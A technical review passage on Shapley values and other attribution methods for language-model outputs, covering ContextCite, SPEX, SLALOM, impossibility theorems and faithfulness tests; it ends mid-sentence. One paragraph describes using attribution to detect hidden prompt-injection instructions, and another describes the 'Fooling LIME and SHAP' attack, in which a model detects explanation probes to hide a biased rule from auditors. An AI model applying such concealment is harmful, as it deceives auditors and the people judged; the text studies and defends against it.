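Chen and Guo studied whether Shapley values for financial text agree with what a financial expert would expect. One test used a model that sorts company descriptions into industries. They started with the description "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" and removed "AI", "lending" or both.

| Words present | Probability of "technology" | Probability of "finance" |
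|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| "AI" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| both | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For the class "technology", "AI" has a value of 0.55 and "lending" has a value of −0.22. For "finance", their values are −0.31 and 0.48. Each word counts for one class and against the other, which a plot of attention weights could not show.

Chen and Guo used the same method to examine a mistake, in which the model gave a hedge fund that uses machine learning a 64% probability of being a technology company and only 14% of being a finance company. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" had a value of 0.50 for "technology", while "quantitative investment management" added only 0.11 to "finance". They conclude that the model responds too weakly to some financial terms.

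For longer texts, Chen and Guo used the risk sections of companies' annual reports. These have about five headings on average, so treating the text under each heading as one part requires only about 32 subsets. GPT-5.2 rated the risk from 0 to 10 for each subset, and they repeated the whole calculation 30 times. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022 averaged 10.0. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 points of that score, market and liquidity risks for 2.75, and general risk factors for 0.22.

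The bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates had cut the value of its investments and customers had withdrawn their deposits. Chen and Guo take the high values for credit and liquidity as a sign that the method works. But GPT-5.2 was released long after the failure, so it may have recognised the bank and rated it with hindsight. The scale also stops at 10, so once some headings have pushed the score close to the top, another serious risk can add little. The values therefore divide a capped total and don't measure each risk on its own.

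Their 95% confidence intervals are narrow (3.92 to 4.15 for credit risks), but they reflect only the variation between runs and don't cover the choice of prompt, headings or model.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, also run a model on randomly shortened texts, but they give up Shapley's properties in return for a much lower cost. ContextCite is the kind of method that AT2 was later designed to match with a single set of learned coefficients. It deletes sentences from a supplied text, keeps the original answer fixed, and measures the answer's probability $p$ each time. It then fits the linear model

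$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $b$ is a constant. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The logarithm stretches probabilities, which can only lie between 0 and 1, over the whole number line, where a linear model fits them better.

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model on only 32 shortened versions of a text with 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, because infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often true for a single statement in an answer. Permutation sampling would need about 98 model calls for just one ordering of the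 sentences.

ContextCite keeps or deletes each sentence with equal probability. Its weights would therefore be Banzhaf values if they were fitted without the penalty and on every subset of sentences. When a text has 98 sentences, nearly all of the shortened versions keep between 39 and 59 of them, so the scores mostly measure what a sentence adds when about half the text is missing. Permutation sampling instead covers all lengths equally.

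A linear model also can't represent how words or sentences change each other's effects. Fitted to the four payoffs of "not good", it would give the right Shapley values, −2.5 and +0.5, with a constant of 0.75, but each of its four predictions would be off by 0.75. In the example with 98 sentences, the fit was good because two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer and their effects were nearly additive.

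Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. Using 32 shortened texts, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and text similarity on every dataset. One of the two measures was how much the answer's log probability fell when they deleted the highest-scoring sentences. On that measure, leave-one-out is by definition the best method for finding the single most important sentence, but it needs one model call per sentence.

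Xiao and colleagues compared ContextCite with TokenShapley on three tests. In the first, the model had to look up a value in a long list. The second compared the top five sentences with the marked source of an answer, and the third measured the fall in log probability for news summaries. The table below shows the Llama 3 results for the first and third tests. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Lookup accuracy | F1 for marked sources | Fall in log probability |
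|---|---|---|---|
| TokenShapley | 100% | 0.417 | 1.01 |
| ContextCite, 8 shortened texts | 82.8% | 0.329 | 0.88 |
| ContextCite, 64 shortened texts | 100% | 0.405 | 1.38 |

TokenShapley was slightly better at finding the marked sources, and ContextCite with 64 shortened texts was clearly better at finding sentences whose removal affected the model. Xiao and colleagues point out that ContextCite directly optimises the removal measure. The difference also arises because only ContextCite runs the language model without the sentences it scores.

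Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, nothing in the text supports the answer, but the misread sentence caused it. Their method, ContextCite, identifies causes, and they used it to find prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a text to control the model's answer. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score of any source more than 95% of the time, for both handwritten and automatically optimised attacks.

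## What Shapley scores leave out or get wrong

ContextCite's linear model can't represent interactions, where one word changes another's effect. The Shapley calculation includes interactions but averages them into one score per word, so very different models can have the same scores.

### Two models with the same scores

In the "not good" example, the sentiment model had Shapley values of −2.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". A second model that simply adds −2.5 if "not" is present and +0.5 if "good" is present would have the same Shapley values.

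| Words present | First model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −1 | −2.5 |
| "good" | +2 | +0.5 |
| both | −2 | −2 |

The additive model has the same Shapley values and the same output for the full phrase. But deleting "not" raises the first model's score to 2 and the additive model's to only 0.5. The Shapley values don't show this difference.

The models differ in the interaction between the words, which is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. It is −2 − (−1) − 2 = −3 in the first model and 0 in the second. The Shapley value divides an interaction equally among the words involved, so in the first model "not" gets −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 and "good" gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

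The two sentences that contain an answer are another example. Each had a Shapley value of 0.5 whether the model needed only one of them or both. Their interaction is −1 if the model needs only one, because the other is then redundant, and +1 if it needs both.

One reply to this objection is to report interactions alongside the single scores. The Shapley interaction index does this for two parts $i$ and $j$ by averaging their interaction over all subsets $S$ of the other parts:

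$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big]$$

With three parts, for example, the index for two of them is the average of their interaction with and without the third. Similar formulas exist for larger groups, and other indices use different weights. The difficulty is the number of groups, since a text of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five.

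### Searching for a few strong interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid checking every group by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. They write the payoff of a subset $S$ as

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

where $T$ runs over all groups of words and $F(T)$ is the coefficient of a group. This is a form of Fourier transform. For "not good", the coefficients are −0.25 for the empty group, 1.25 for "not", −0.25 for "good" and −0.75 for the pair. Multiplying the single-word coefficients by −2 gives the scores −2.5 and +0.5, and multiplying the pair's by 4 gives the interaction of −3. With more than two words, the same multiplications give Banzhaf values and Banzhaf interactions.

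SPEX finds the large coefficients by hiding words in planned patterns. The first patterns sort the coefficients into bins, and SPEX measures only the sum in each bin. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them. Further patterns flip a coefficient's sign or leave it unchanged, depending on which words are in its group. The sequence of signs identifies the group, and an error-correcting code from digital communications allows for some wrong signs. After finding a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the other bins and searches again.

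This works for texts of about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier interaction methods stopped at about 20. At the setting Kang and colleagues mainly used, it still needed 31,488 model calls for a text of 93 to 215 parts and 43,008 for one of 974 to 1,992 parts.

They tested how well each method's scores predicted the model's output for 10,000 random maskings of a text. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. They used DistilBERT for the film reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the other two datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph.

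| Text | SPEX | Banzhaf values | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

Shapley values do very badly in the last column, partly because the test measures something they are not designed for. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values only have to add up to the right total. In "not good", they predict the empty and the full phrase exactly but miss both single words by 1.5, which gives an R² of 0.49. Adding a constant of 0.75 to every prediction raises R² to 0.74 without changing either word's score. Estimation errors probably explain much of the remaining shortfall, since KernelSHAP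 is noisy with so many words.

Banzhaf values are a fairer comparison because they come from a linear model fitted to the same kind of random masking. SPEX beats them by 0.07 to 0.14 on the four sets of longer texts in the table, and by 0.49 on short HotpotQA texts, so interactions matter a great deal when a model has to combine a few sentences.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, then asked the model whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true. It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. KernelSHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever" together, which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the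 puzzle.

For a small Llama model on the same puzzle, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says only that pulling the lever may strain an unstretched muscle. Removing that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. The removal tests the explanation directly, but on only one prompt.

SPEX was also more likely than other interaction methods to find the sentences people had marked as necessary for HotpotQA answers. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these annotations only list individual sentences, while SPEX outputs combinations, so the comparison can't show whether SPEX found the right combinations.

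### Fewer calls with decision trees

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of calls by using another regularity, which is that when a group of words interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. If "never", "fails" and "impress" interact, for instance, "never" and "fails" probably do too. The researchers took the strongest interactions in 20 examples from each of two tasks and removed one word at a time from each group. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups were also among the strongest.

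ProxySPEX therefore fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs for randomly masked texts. Each tree splits on one word at a time, so it tends to find a small group of words first and then extend it. ProxySPEX extracts the interactions from the finished trees without calling the model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all of the trees' accuracy.

ProxySPEX produced explanations as faithful as those from SPEX with about a tenth as many model calls. It predicted the model's output roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, the linear method in ContextCite. The tests used 1,300 to 5,300 calls for a text of 100 parts, still far more than ContextCite's 32.

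The trees are less reliable when an interaction has no simpler effects to build on. Suppose the payoff is 1 if exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. Neither word has any effect on average, so splitting on either one first does not improve the tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that trees do poorly on such functions. They also warn that people find interactions harder to read than single scores.

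Another weakness of ProxySPEX is that it reports the trees' interactions, which may differ from the language model's. ProxySHAP, introduced in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), also fits trees, but it can estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them back. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets.

The correction gets noisier with more parts and larger groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 parts. For a long prompt, their method usually has to rely on the trees alone, although it extracts interactions from them more efficiently and can use deeper trees.

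### Can a transformer be additive?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) make a stronger objection in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, a transformer can't compute a plain sum of word scores, and argue that such scores therefore describe transformers poorly.

In an additive model, the output for tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

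where $b$ is a constant and $w_i(t_i)$ is the score of token $t_i$ at position $i$. Suppose "perfect" has a score of 1.5 at every position. The output must then rise by 1.5 each time we add another "perfect" to the text.

If a transformer without position vectors reads a text that consists only of "perfect", repeated any number of times, every copy has the same value vector. The attention weights add up to 1, so attention produces an average of identical vectors, which is that same vector. Every position then leaves the first layer with the same vector, and the argument repeats in each later layer. The output is therefore the same for one copy as for ten. The only additive functions that avoid the contradiction are constants and those that depend on the first token alone.

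The proof assumes that the formula holds for texts of every length up to the maximum and that the model has no position vectors. Position vectors or a fixed [CLS] token would let a model distinguish one copy of "perfect" from ten. With a [CLS] token and equal attention to all tokens, "perfect" receives 1/2 of the attention with one copy, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. In principle, the feed-forward network could compute the number of copies from this share.

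Leemann and colleagues acknowledge the gap for position vectors. They argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't undo the softmax for every possible text, and they support this with tests on unmodified models. They made texts from ten words with known scores, labelled them with an additive rule, and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on them. When "perfect" was repeated, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while an ordinary fully connected network learned the linear increase.

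The Shapley values for "perfect" should have been 1.5 at every length. For BERT and GPT-2, they were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, as we should expect if the output is nearly constant. An output of 6 divided among two copies gives 3 each, while the same output divided among twelve gives 0.5 each.

These Shapley values still correctly divide what the transformers computed, even though the models had not learned the additive rule. The theorem can't rule out Shapley values, because they exist for any payoff function, additive or not. But it does mean that we can't treat them as a formula for the model's output on other texts, or assume that they recover the rule behind the training data.

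The theorem also covers all texts, while an explanation usually concerns one text and subsets of its words, where a transformer may be close to additive. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Banzhaf values reached an R² of 0.59 to 0.84 on film reviews, but only 0.29 to 0.53 on the two question-answering datasets, so how much a single score per word leaves out depends heavily on the task.

### Two scores per word

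Leemann and colleagues propose a replacement, SLALOM, that gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$. Its output is a weighted average of the values, with weights from a softmax over the importances:

$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

A token's value is the output for a text that contains only that token. Its importance determines its weight relative to other tokens. Suppose "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0, and "awful" has a value of −3 and an importance of 3. The weights are 0.05 and 0.95, so the output for both is about −2.8, whereas adding the two values would give −2. In one real film review, Leemann and colleagues found that "the" had a positive value but very low importance.

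One test measured how well several methods predicted the change in a model's output when up to ten random words were removed from a text. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, AttnLRP. This version of SLALOM learns from texts with a few words removed, which gives it an advantage in this test. On a standard test of how well methods rank words, it tied with KernelSHAP, at 0.032 each. With 5,000 model calls each, SLALOM took 2.0 to 3.8 seconds per text and KernelSHAP took 11.6 seconds.

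However, SLALOM can't represent the "not good" example. The two words' values would have to be −1 and 2, and no weighted average of these can reach −2. Words in SLALOM interact only by taking weight from each other, so one word can dilute another's effect but can't reverse it. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases or clauses. They recommend it only for models with attention-like behaviour, and its results were less reliable on Mamba.

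### What stands in for a missing word

Removing words creates unnatural inputs, and a model's output for them may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary text. In the SPEX tests, for example, unknown-word tokens replaced about half the words in a typical masked film review.

One alternative is to fill the gaps with plausible words, but this can give credit to words the model ignores. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "Paris" and 0 otherwise, and that "Paris" and "France" always occur together in the data. If we explain a text containing both by deleting words, "Paris" gets a score of 1 and "France" gets 0. If we instead fill gaps with what usually appears there, keeping either word makes the output 1, because "France" is enough to restore "Paris". Assume that with both words removed, the filled-in text almost never mentions Paris, so the average output is close to 0. Each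 word then gets about 0.5, although the classifier ignores "France".

In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi examine how reasonable payoff functions can disagree in this way. They favour replacing missing features with fixed baseline values, a method that never credits a feature the model ignores. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues argue that the available fixes add complications, such as a need for causal reasoning.

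Both answers in the Paris example are valid. Deletion shows which word the classifier uses, and filling the gaps shows which words are informative about its output. Readers can easily confuse the two if a report gives only "the Shapley values" without saying which method produced them. Chen and Guo defend fixed replacements for financial text because they make scores meaningfully comparable between features in one model and for the same feature across models. Someone still has to choose a sensible replacement for each phrase.

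A developer can also exploit the unnatural inputs to hide a model's bias. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that check whether an input looks real or altered by an explanation program. The classifiers apply a biased rule, for example one based on race, to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to the rest. The explanations then mostly reflect the harmless rule, even though the biased rule makes every real decision.

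Someone has to build this attack deliberately, so it isn't evidence that ordinary models behave this way. It matters most when a company has a reason to hide something from an auditor. Auditors can make altered inputs harder for the model to detect by filling gaps with realistic text. They can also change one sensitive detail in a complete, natural text and compare the outputs.

### A positive score can accompany a negative effect

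Users often want to know what would happen if one input changed a little, such as whether a higher income would help a loan application. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley values can be no better than guessing for such questions.

The theorem covers every method with two properties. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline inputs. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. KernelSHAP's target values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

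A model with one feature shows why this isn't enough. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, the score must be $f(1)-f(0)$, whatever the function does in between.

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(0.5)$ | $f(1)$ | Score | Direction near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | rising |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | falling |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | rising |

The feature has the same Shapley score in models A and B, but increasing it has opposite effects on their outputs. In model C, the feature's score is zero even though the output changes with the feature.

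Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. They construct a model for any combination of score and behaviour near the input. In the worst case, a rule that infers from the score whether the output is rising has a true positive rate no higher than its false positive rate, so it does no better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the region of interest and that the model can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can.

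A worst case might never occur in practice, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested 20 inputs per network. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to random guessing.

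*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because nobody expects a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. This understates the result, since model B needs only one bend. The paper proves its own impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes models that score whole groups of features and add up the groups' contributions to make the prediction.

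The theorem applies less directly to text because it concerns features with many possible values, while a word in a Shapley calculation is either present or missing. But interactions between words cause a similar failure. "Good" has a Shapley value of +0.5 in "not good", yet deleting it raises the score from −2 to −1. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question first and then query the model directly. For example, a user can test whether an answer depends on a sentence by running the model without that sentence.

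*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, which applies to any method that ranks features. Suppose a hospital marker and a date stamp always appear together, and two equally accurate classifiers rely on different ones. A faithful ranking puts the marker first for one classifier and the stamp first for the other. Any ranking used for both must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features tied. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn about the disease from the scores, but not for someone who wants to know what one particular classifier does, because classifiers that rely on different features should have different rankings.

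### Irrelevant features with high scores

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) judge Shapley values against a logical definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

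Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that for some classifiers an irrelevant feature gets a higher Shapley score than a relevant one. Their example is a decision tree with four yes/no features, which outputs 0 when all four are 0. For that input, the only minimal sufficient set consists of features 2, 3 and 4, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Changing any one of the other three changes the prediction, while changing feature 1 alone does not.

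A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program rates messages for urgency. Any message with the word "invoice" gets a 1. Other messages get 0 if they contain "thanks" and 4 if they don't. Our message contains both words, so it gets a 1. "Invoice" guarantees that rating, so "thanks" is irrelevant.

Marques-Silva and Huang use the average output over all inputs that match the known features as the payoff. Here it is 1.5 if we know nothing, 0.5 if we know only that "thanks" is present, and 1 whenever we know that "invoice" is present. The Shapley value of "invoice" is 0, the average of −0.5 and +0.5, even though that word determines the rating. The whole difference from 1.5 is attributed to the irrelevant word "thanks", whose value is −0.5, the average of −1 and 0.

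The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about what the scores should mean. "Thanks" does affect the rating of messages without "invoice", and the Shapley calculation includes such messages. Similarly, feature 1 affects the decision tree's output on some of the inputs the calculation includes. If feature 4 were 1, the tree would output 1 with feature 1 at 0, and 0 with feature 1 at 1. Logical relevance depends on what guarantees this prediction, while these Shapley values measure how much each feature moves the average output.

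A different payoff removes the conflict. This payoff is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. An irrelevant feature never changes it, so the null-player property gives that feature a score of zero. In the example, "invoice" gets 1 and "thanks" gets 0. The problem is therefore the choice of payoff, not Shapley's averaging. But nobody can check what a large language model would output for every possible way of filling in the unknown parts of a prompt, so this fix is practical only for small or specially structured models.

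### Do attention and gradient methods escape?

Rollout, Grad-SAM and AttnLRP also produce one score per token, so, like Shapley values, they don't capture interactions between tokens. An attention matrix has an entry for each pair of words, but a large weight between "not" and "good" doesn't show that one reverses the other. When Leemann and colleagues removed words and used each method's scores as a linear prediction of the model's output, AttnLRP and gradient methods had the same difficulty as KernelSHAP.

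Methods that use only the original text avoid the problems with missing words, and Slack and colleagues' particular attack doesn't work on them. AtMan, AT2 and DeltaTrace lack this protection because they suppress, hide or replace tokens. Attention has its own weakness, since Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models that made the same predictions with different attention weights.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies fully to Integrated Gradients but not to plain gradients, which they prove are reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. This guarantee is less useful for text than for quantities like income or blood pressure, because a tiny change to a word's vector usually doesn't produce another word. The theorem doesn't cover attention weights, because they don't add up to a difference in output, but they also don't show whether a word raises or lowers the output.

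Attention weights don't reliably show logical relevance, because a softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero, including tokens that can't affect the prediction. Gradients can make the opposite error and give a relevant but saturated feature a score of zero.

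## How competing attributions are tested

Attention weights, gradients and Shapley values can give different answers about the same prediction, so a user needs a way to test them. Looking at the heatmaps isn't enough, because an outline of a bird seems to explain the answer "bird" whether or not the classifier used the outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Heatmaps from some attribution methods looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, even though the edge detector doesn't use the classifier.

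### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down in 17 steps. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. They also trained small networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training images, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the real labels. A heatmap that stays the same in these tests can't help anyone find a fault in what the model learned.

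Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The bird was still visible in its maps after several steps, because the method multiplies gradients by the input image, but the signs of the scores stopped correlating with the original signs almost immediately.

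Grad-CAM's result also depends on how one measures change. On structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two pictures, its maps stayed among the closest to the originals, with scores near those of guided backpropagation. A likely reason is that randomising only the top layers leaves the feature maps below them unchanged, and any weighted sum of the same smooth feature maps tends to be bright in similar places.

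Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a program that drew new random noise each time would also pass. Grad-CAM passes, even though Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that it can highlight regions the network can't use.

Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. A faithful map should highlight a different object for each model. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. Many ordinary photographs have only one main object, so a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps that outline it.

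### What removal measures

Deletion tests come closer to testing faithfulness because they measure how the model responds when its input changes. Two common forms are comprehensiveness, which removes the highest-ranked parts of the input and measures how much the output changes, and sufficiency, which keeps only those parts and measures how much of the output remains.

Both tests depend on what replaces the missing parts. In Jia and colleagues' wafer-map study, switching the replacement from zeros to blur reversed the order of the models. With text, any way of removing a word can produce unnatural input, so the output may change because the text looks strange rather than because the model lost evidence it had used.

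One way to test attributions is to remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. In the sufficiency version of this soft test, a word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the trials. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that random scores beat DeepLIFT on film reviews because they left more of the review in place. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got a sufficiency score of 0.132. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input, kept only 20 words and got 0.087.

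Huang and Chan fix this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes their average equal a chosen target. Squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.34. This way, each method keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95%. With this correction, random scores came last on the film reviews. But the inputs are still unnatural, because the test sets whole word vectors to zero.

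### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which deals with unnatural inputs differently, by training a new network on them. An attribution method first ranks the pixels in every training and test image. ROAR then replaces the top-ranked share of pixels with a constant colour, trains the new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because this network has seen blanked-out pixels throughout training, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. On several large image datasets, many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels.

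However, the new network isn't the one the attribution explained. Suppose every positive scan has both a hospital marker and a date stamp, and the original classifier used only the marker. A faithful map ranks the marker first. After ROAR removes the marker, the new network can learn to use the stamp, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the faithful map looks useless. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label is found only in the highlighted pixels. It also requires training a new network for every method and every share of pixels removed, which is impractical for a large language model.

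### Judging removal by removal

Shapley values are averages of removal effects, so a deletion test partly checks them against their own definition. Suppose a classifier's score falls by 0.3 whenever the first word of a text is replaced with a mask token, whatever the word was. A Shapley calculation that uses mask tokens gives the first word a value of 0.3. A deletion test that uses mask tokens measures the same fall and seems to confirm that value. If we instead replace the word with another ordinary word, the 0.3 fall disappears.

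The same concern applies to RISE, ContextCite and AT2, which all learn from altered inputs. Huang and Chan raise it for Value Zeroing, which zeroes the representation of one token at a time and measures the change in the output. They note that, in theory, no method should beat Value Zeroing in a deletion test that measures the change in probability. They counted changes in the predicted class instead, which weakens this advantage. Value Zeroing still had the best average on Llama 3.1 8B, but plain attention beat it on Mistral 7B.

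A good deletion score is useful for predicting what will happen if a passage is removed, but it is weaker evidence about how the model handled the intact text. If the attribution method also works by replacing text, the test is partly circular. A tester can reduce this circularity by using a different kind of replacement.

### When the output is a whole text

Deletion is harder to interpret when a model writes its answer. Suppose a prompt asks for advice on sleep "in French". If those two words are deleted, the model writes in English, and its new answer may share no words with the old one. The first changed word also becomes part of the input for every later word, so small differences can grow. Li and colleagues measured only plausibility for this reason.

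The usual remedy is to measure the probability the model gives its original answer, as some Shapley calculations do. To test CAGE, Walker and Ewetz removed whole sentences from prompts and measured this probability. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* likewise compares attribution methods on a fixed response, using six language models.

Holding the answer fixed can hide an effect, though. In the French example, the probability of the answer's first word might fall from 0.9 to 0.01 when "in French" is missing. The later words may stay almost as probable as before, because the French word already in place makes a French continuation likely. The log probability of the first word falls by 4.5, but the average fall over a 20-word answer is only about 0.2. Huang and Chan average over every fifth generated token, so their test could miss much of such an effect.

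A small effect can also mean that the model could answer without the supplied text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every method it tested, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. A model that learned in training where the Eiffel Tower is will still answer "Paris" after the tester removes the sentence that gives its location.

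### Planting a cue

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a model whose main evidence they know. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added artificial tokens to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one token always meant a positive label and another always meant a negative one. In a harder version, both tokens appeared in every altered text and only their order determined the label. The altered examples made the training sets 20% larger.

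Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the cue. On test texts containing the cue, BERT was right at least 99.7% of the time in every version of the experiment. Models trained on the original data were right only 50% of the time on the same texts, so the ordinary words did not help predict the new labels. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest.

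Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even with simple cues, while a method that earlier researchers had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well for BERT. Details such as whether the gradient is taken of a logit or a probability could greatly affect the results. A result for one implementation of Integrated Gradients may therefore not apply to another.

The main limitation is that a planted cue is usually much simpler than real evidence. A method that finds one decisive token may still fail on a review whose tone depends on fifty words. The test also provides little evidence of how a method should score the remaining words, which may have a small influence.

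Passages marked by people can't replace a planted cue, because they test only whether an attribution looks plausible to people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, reports that methods that score well on tests of model behaviour often miss the words people marked in the ERASER collection of texts.

### What disagreement means

Bastings and colleagues show four methods disagreeing about how to score the word "eastwood" in the input to a BERT sentiment classifier. The length of the gradient gives it the highest score in the sentence. Gradient times input and LIME, which fits a linear model to altered texts, give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients puts it in the middle.

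Some of this disagreement may be only apparent. A gradient's length is never negative, but gradient times input can be. A word that strongly opposes the prediction can therefore rank first by gradient length and last by gradient times input, and both scores can be right. Similarly, when two sentences contain the same fact, leave-one-out and Shapley values can both be correct even if they differ, because they measure different things. Disagreement is evidence of an error only if the methods are meant to measure the same thing, and even then it doesn't show which method is wrong.

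Attribution methods can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can share a fault. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into simpler components. It compared Shapley-based scores, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input with the effects of changing the features directly. Methods that agreed with each other were not reliably closer to those effects. This result may not apply to words in a prompt, since the study tested internal features.

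### Attention and gradients on the same models

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often consider gradients more faithful than attention because they measure the model's sensitivity directly. Huang and Chan's results don't support a general rule. They compared both kinds of method on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, along with their own method, Grad-ELLM, which adapts the Grad-CAM formula to language models. For each layer it computes

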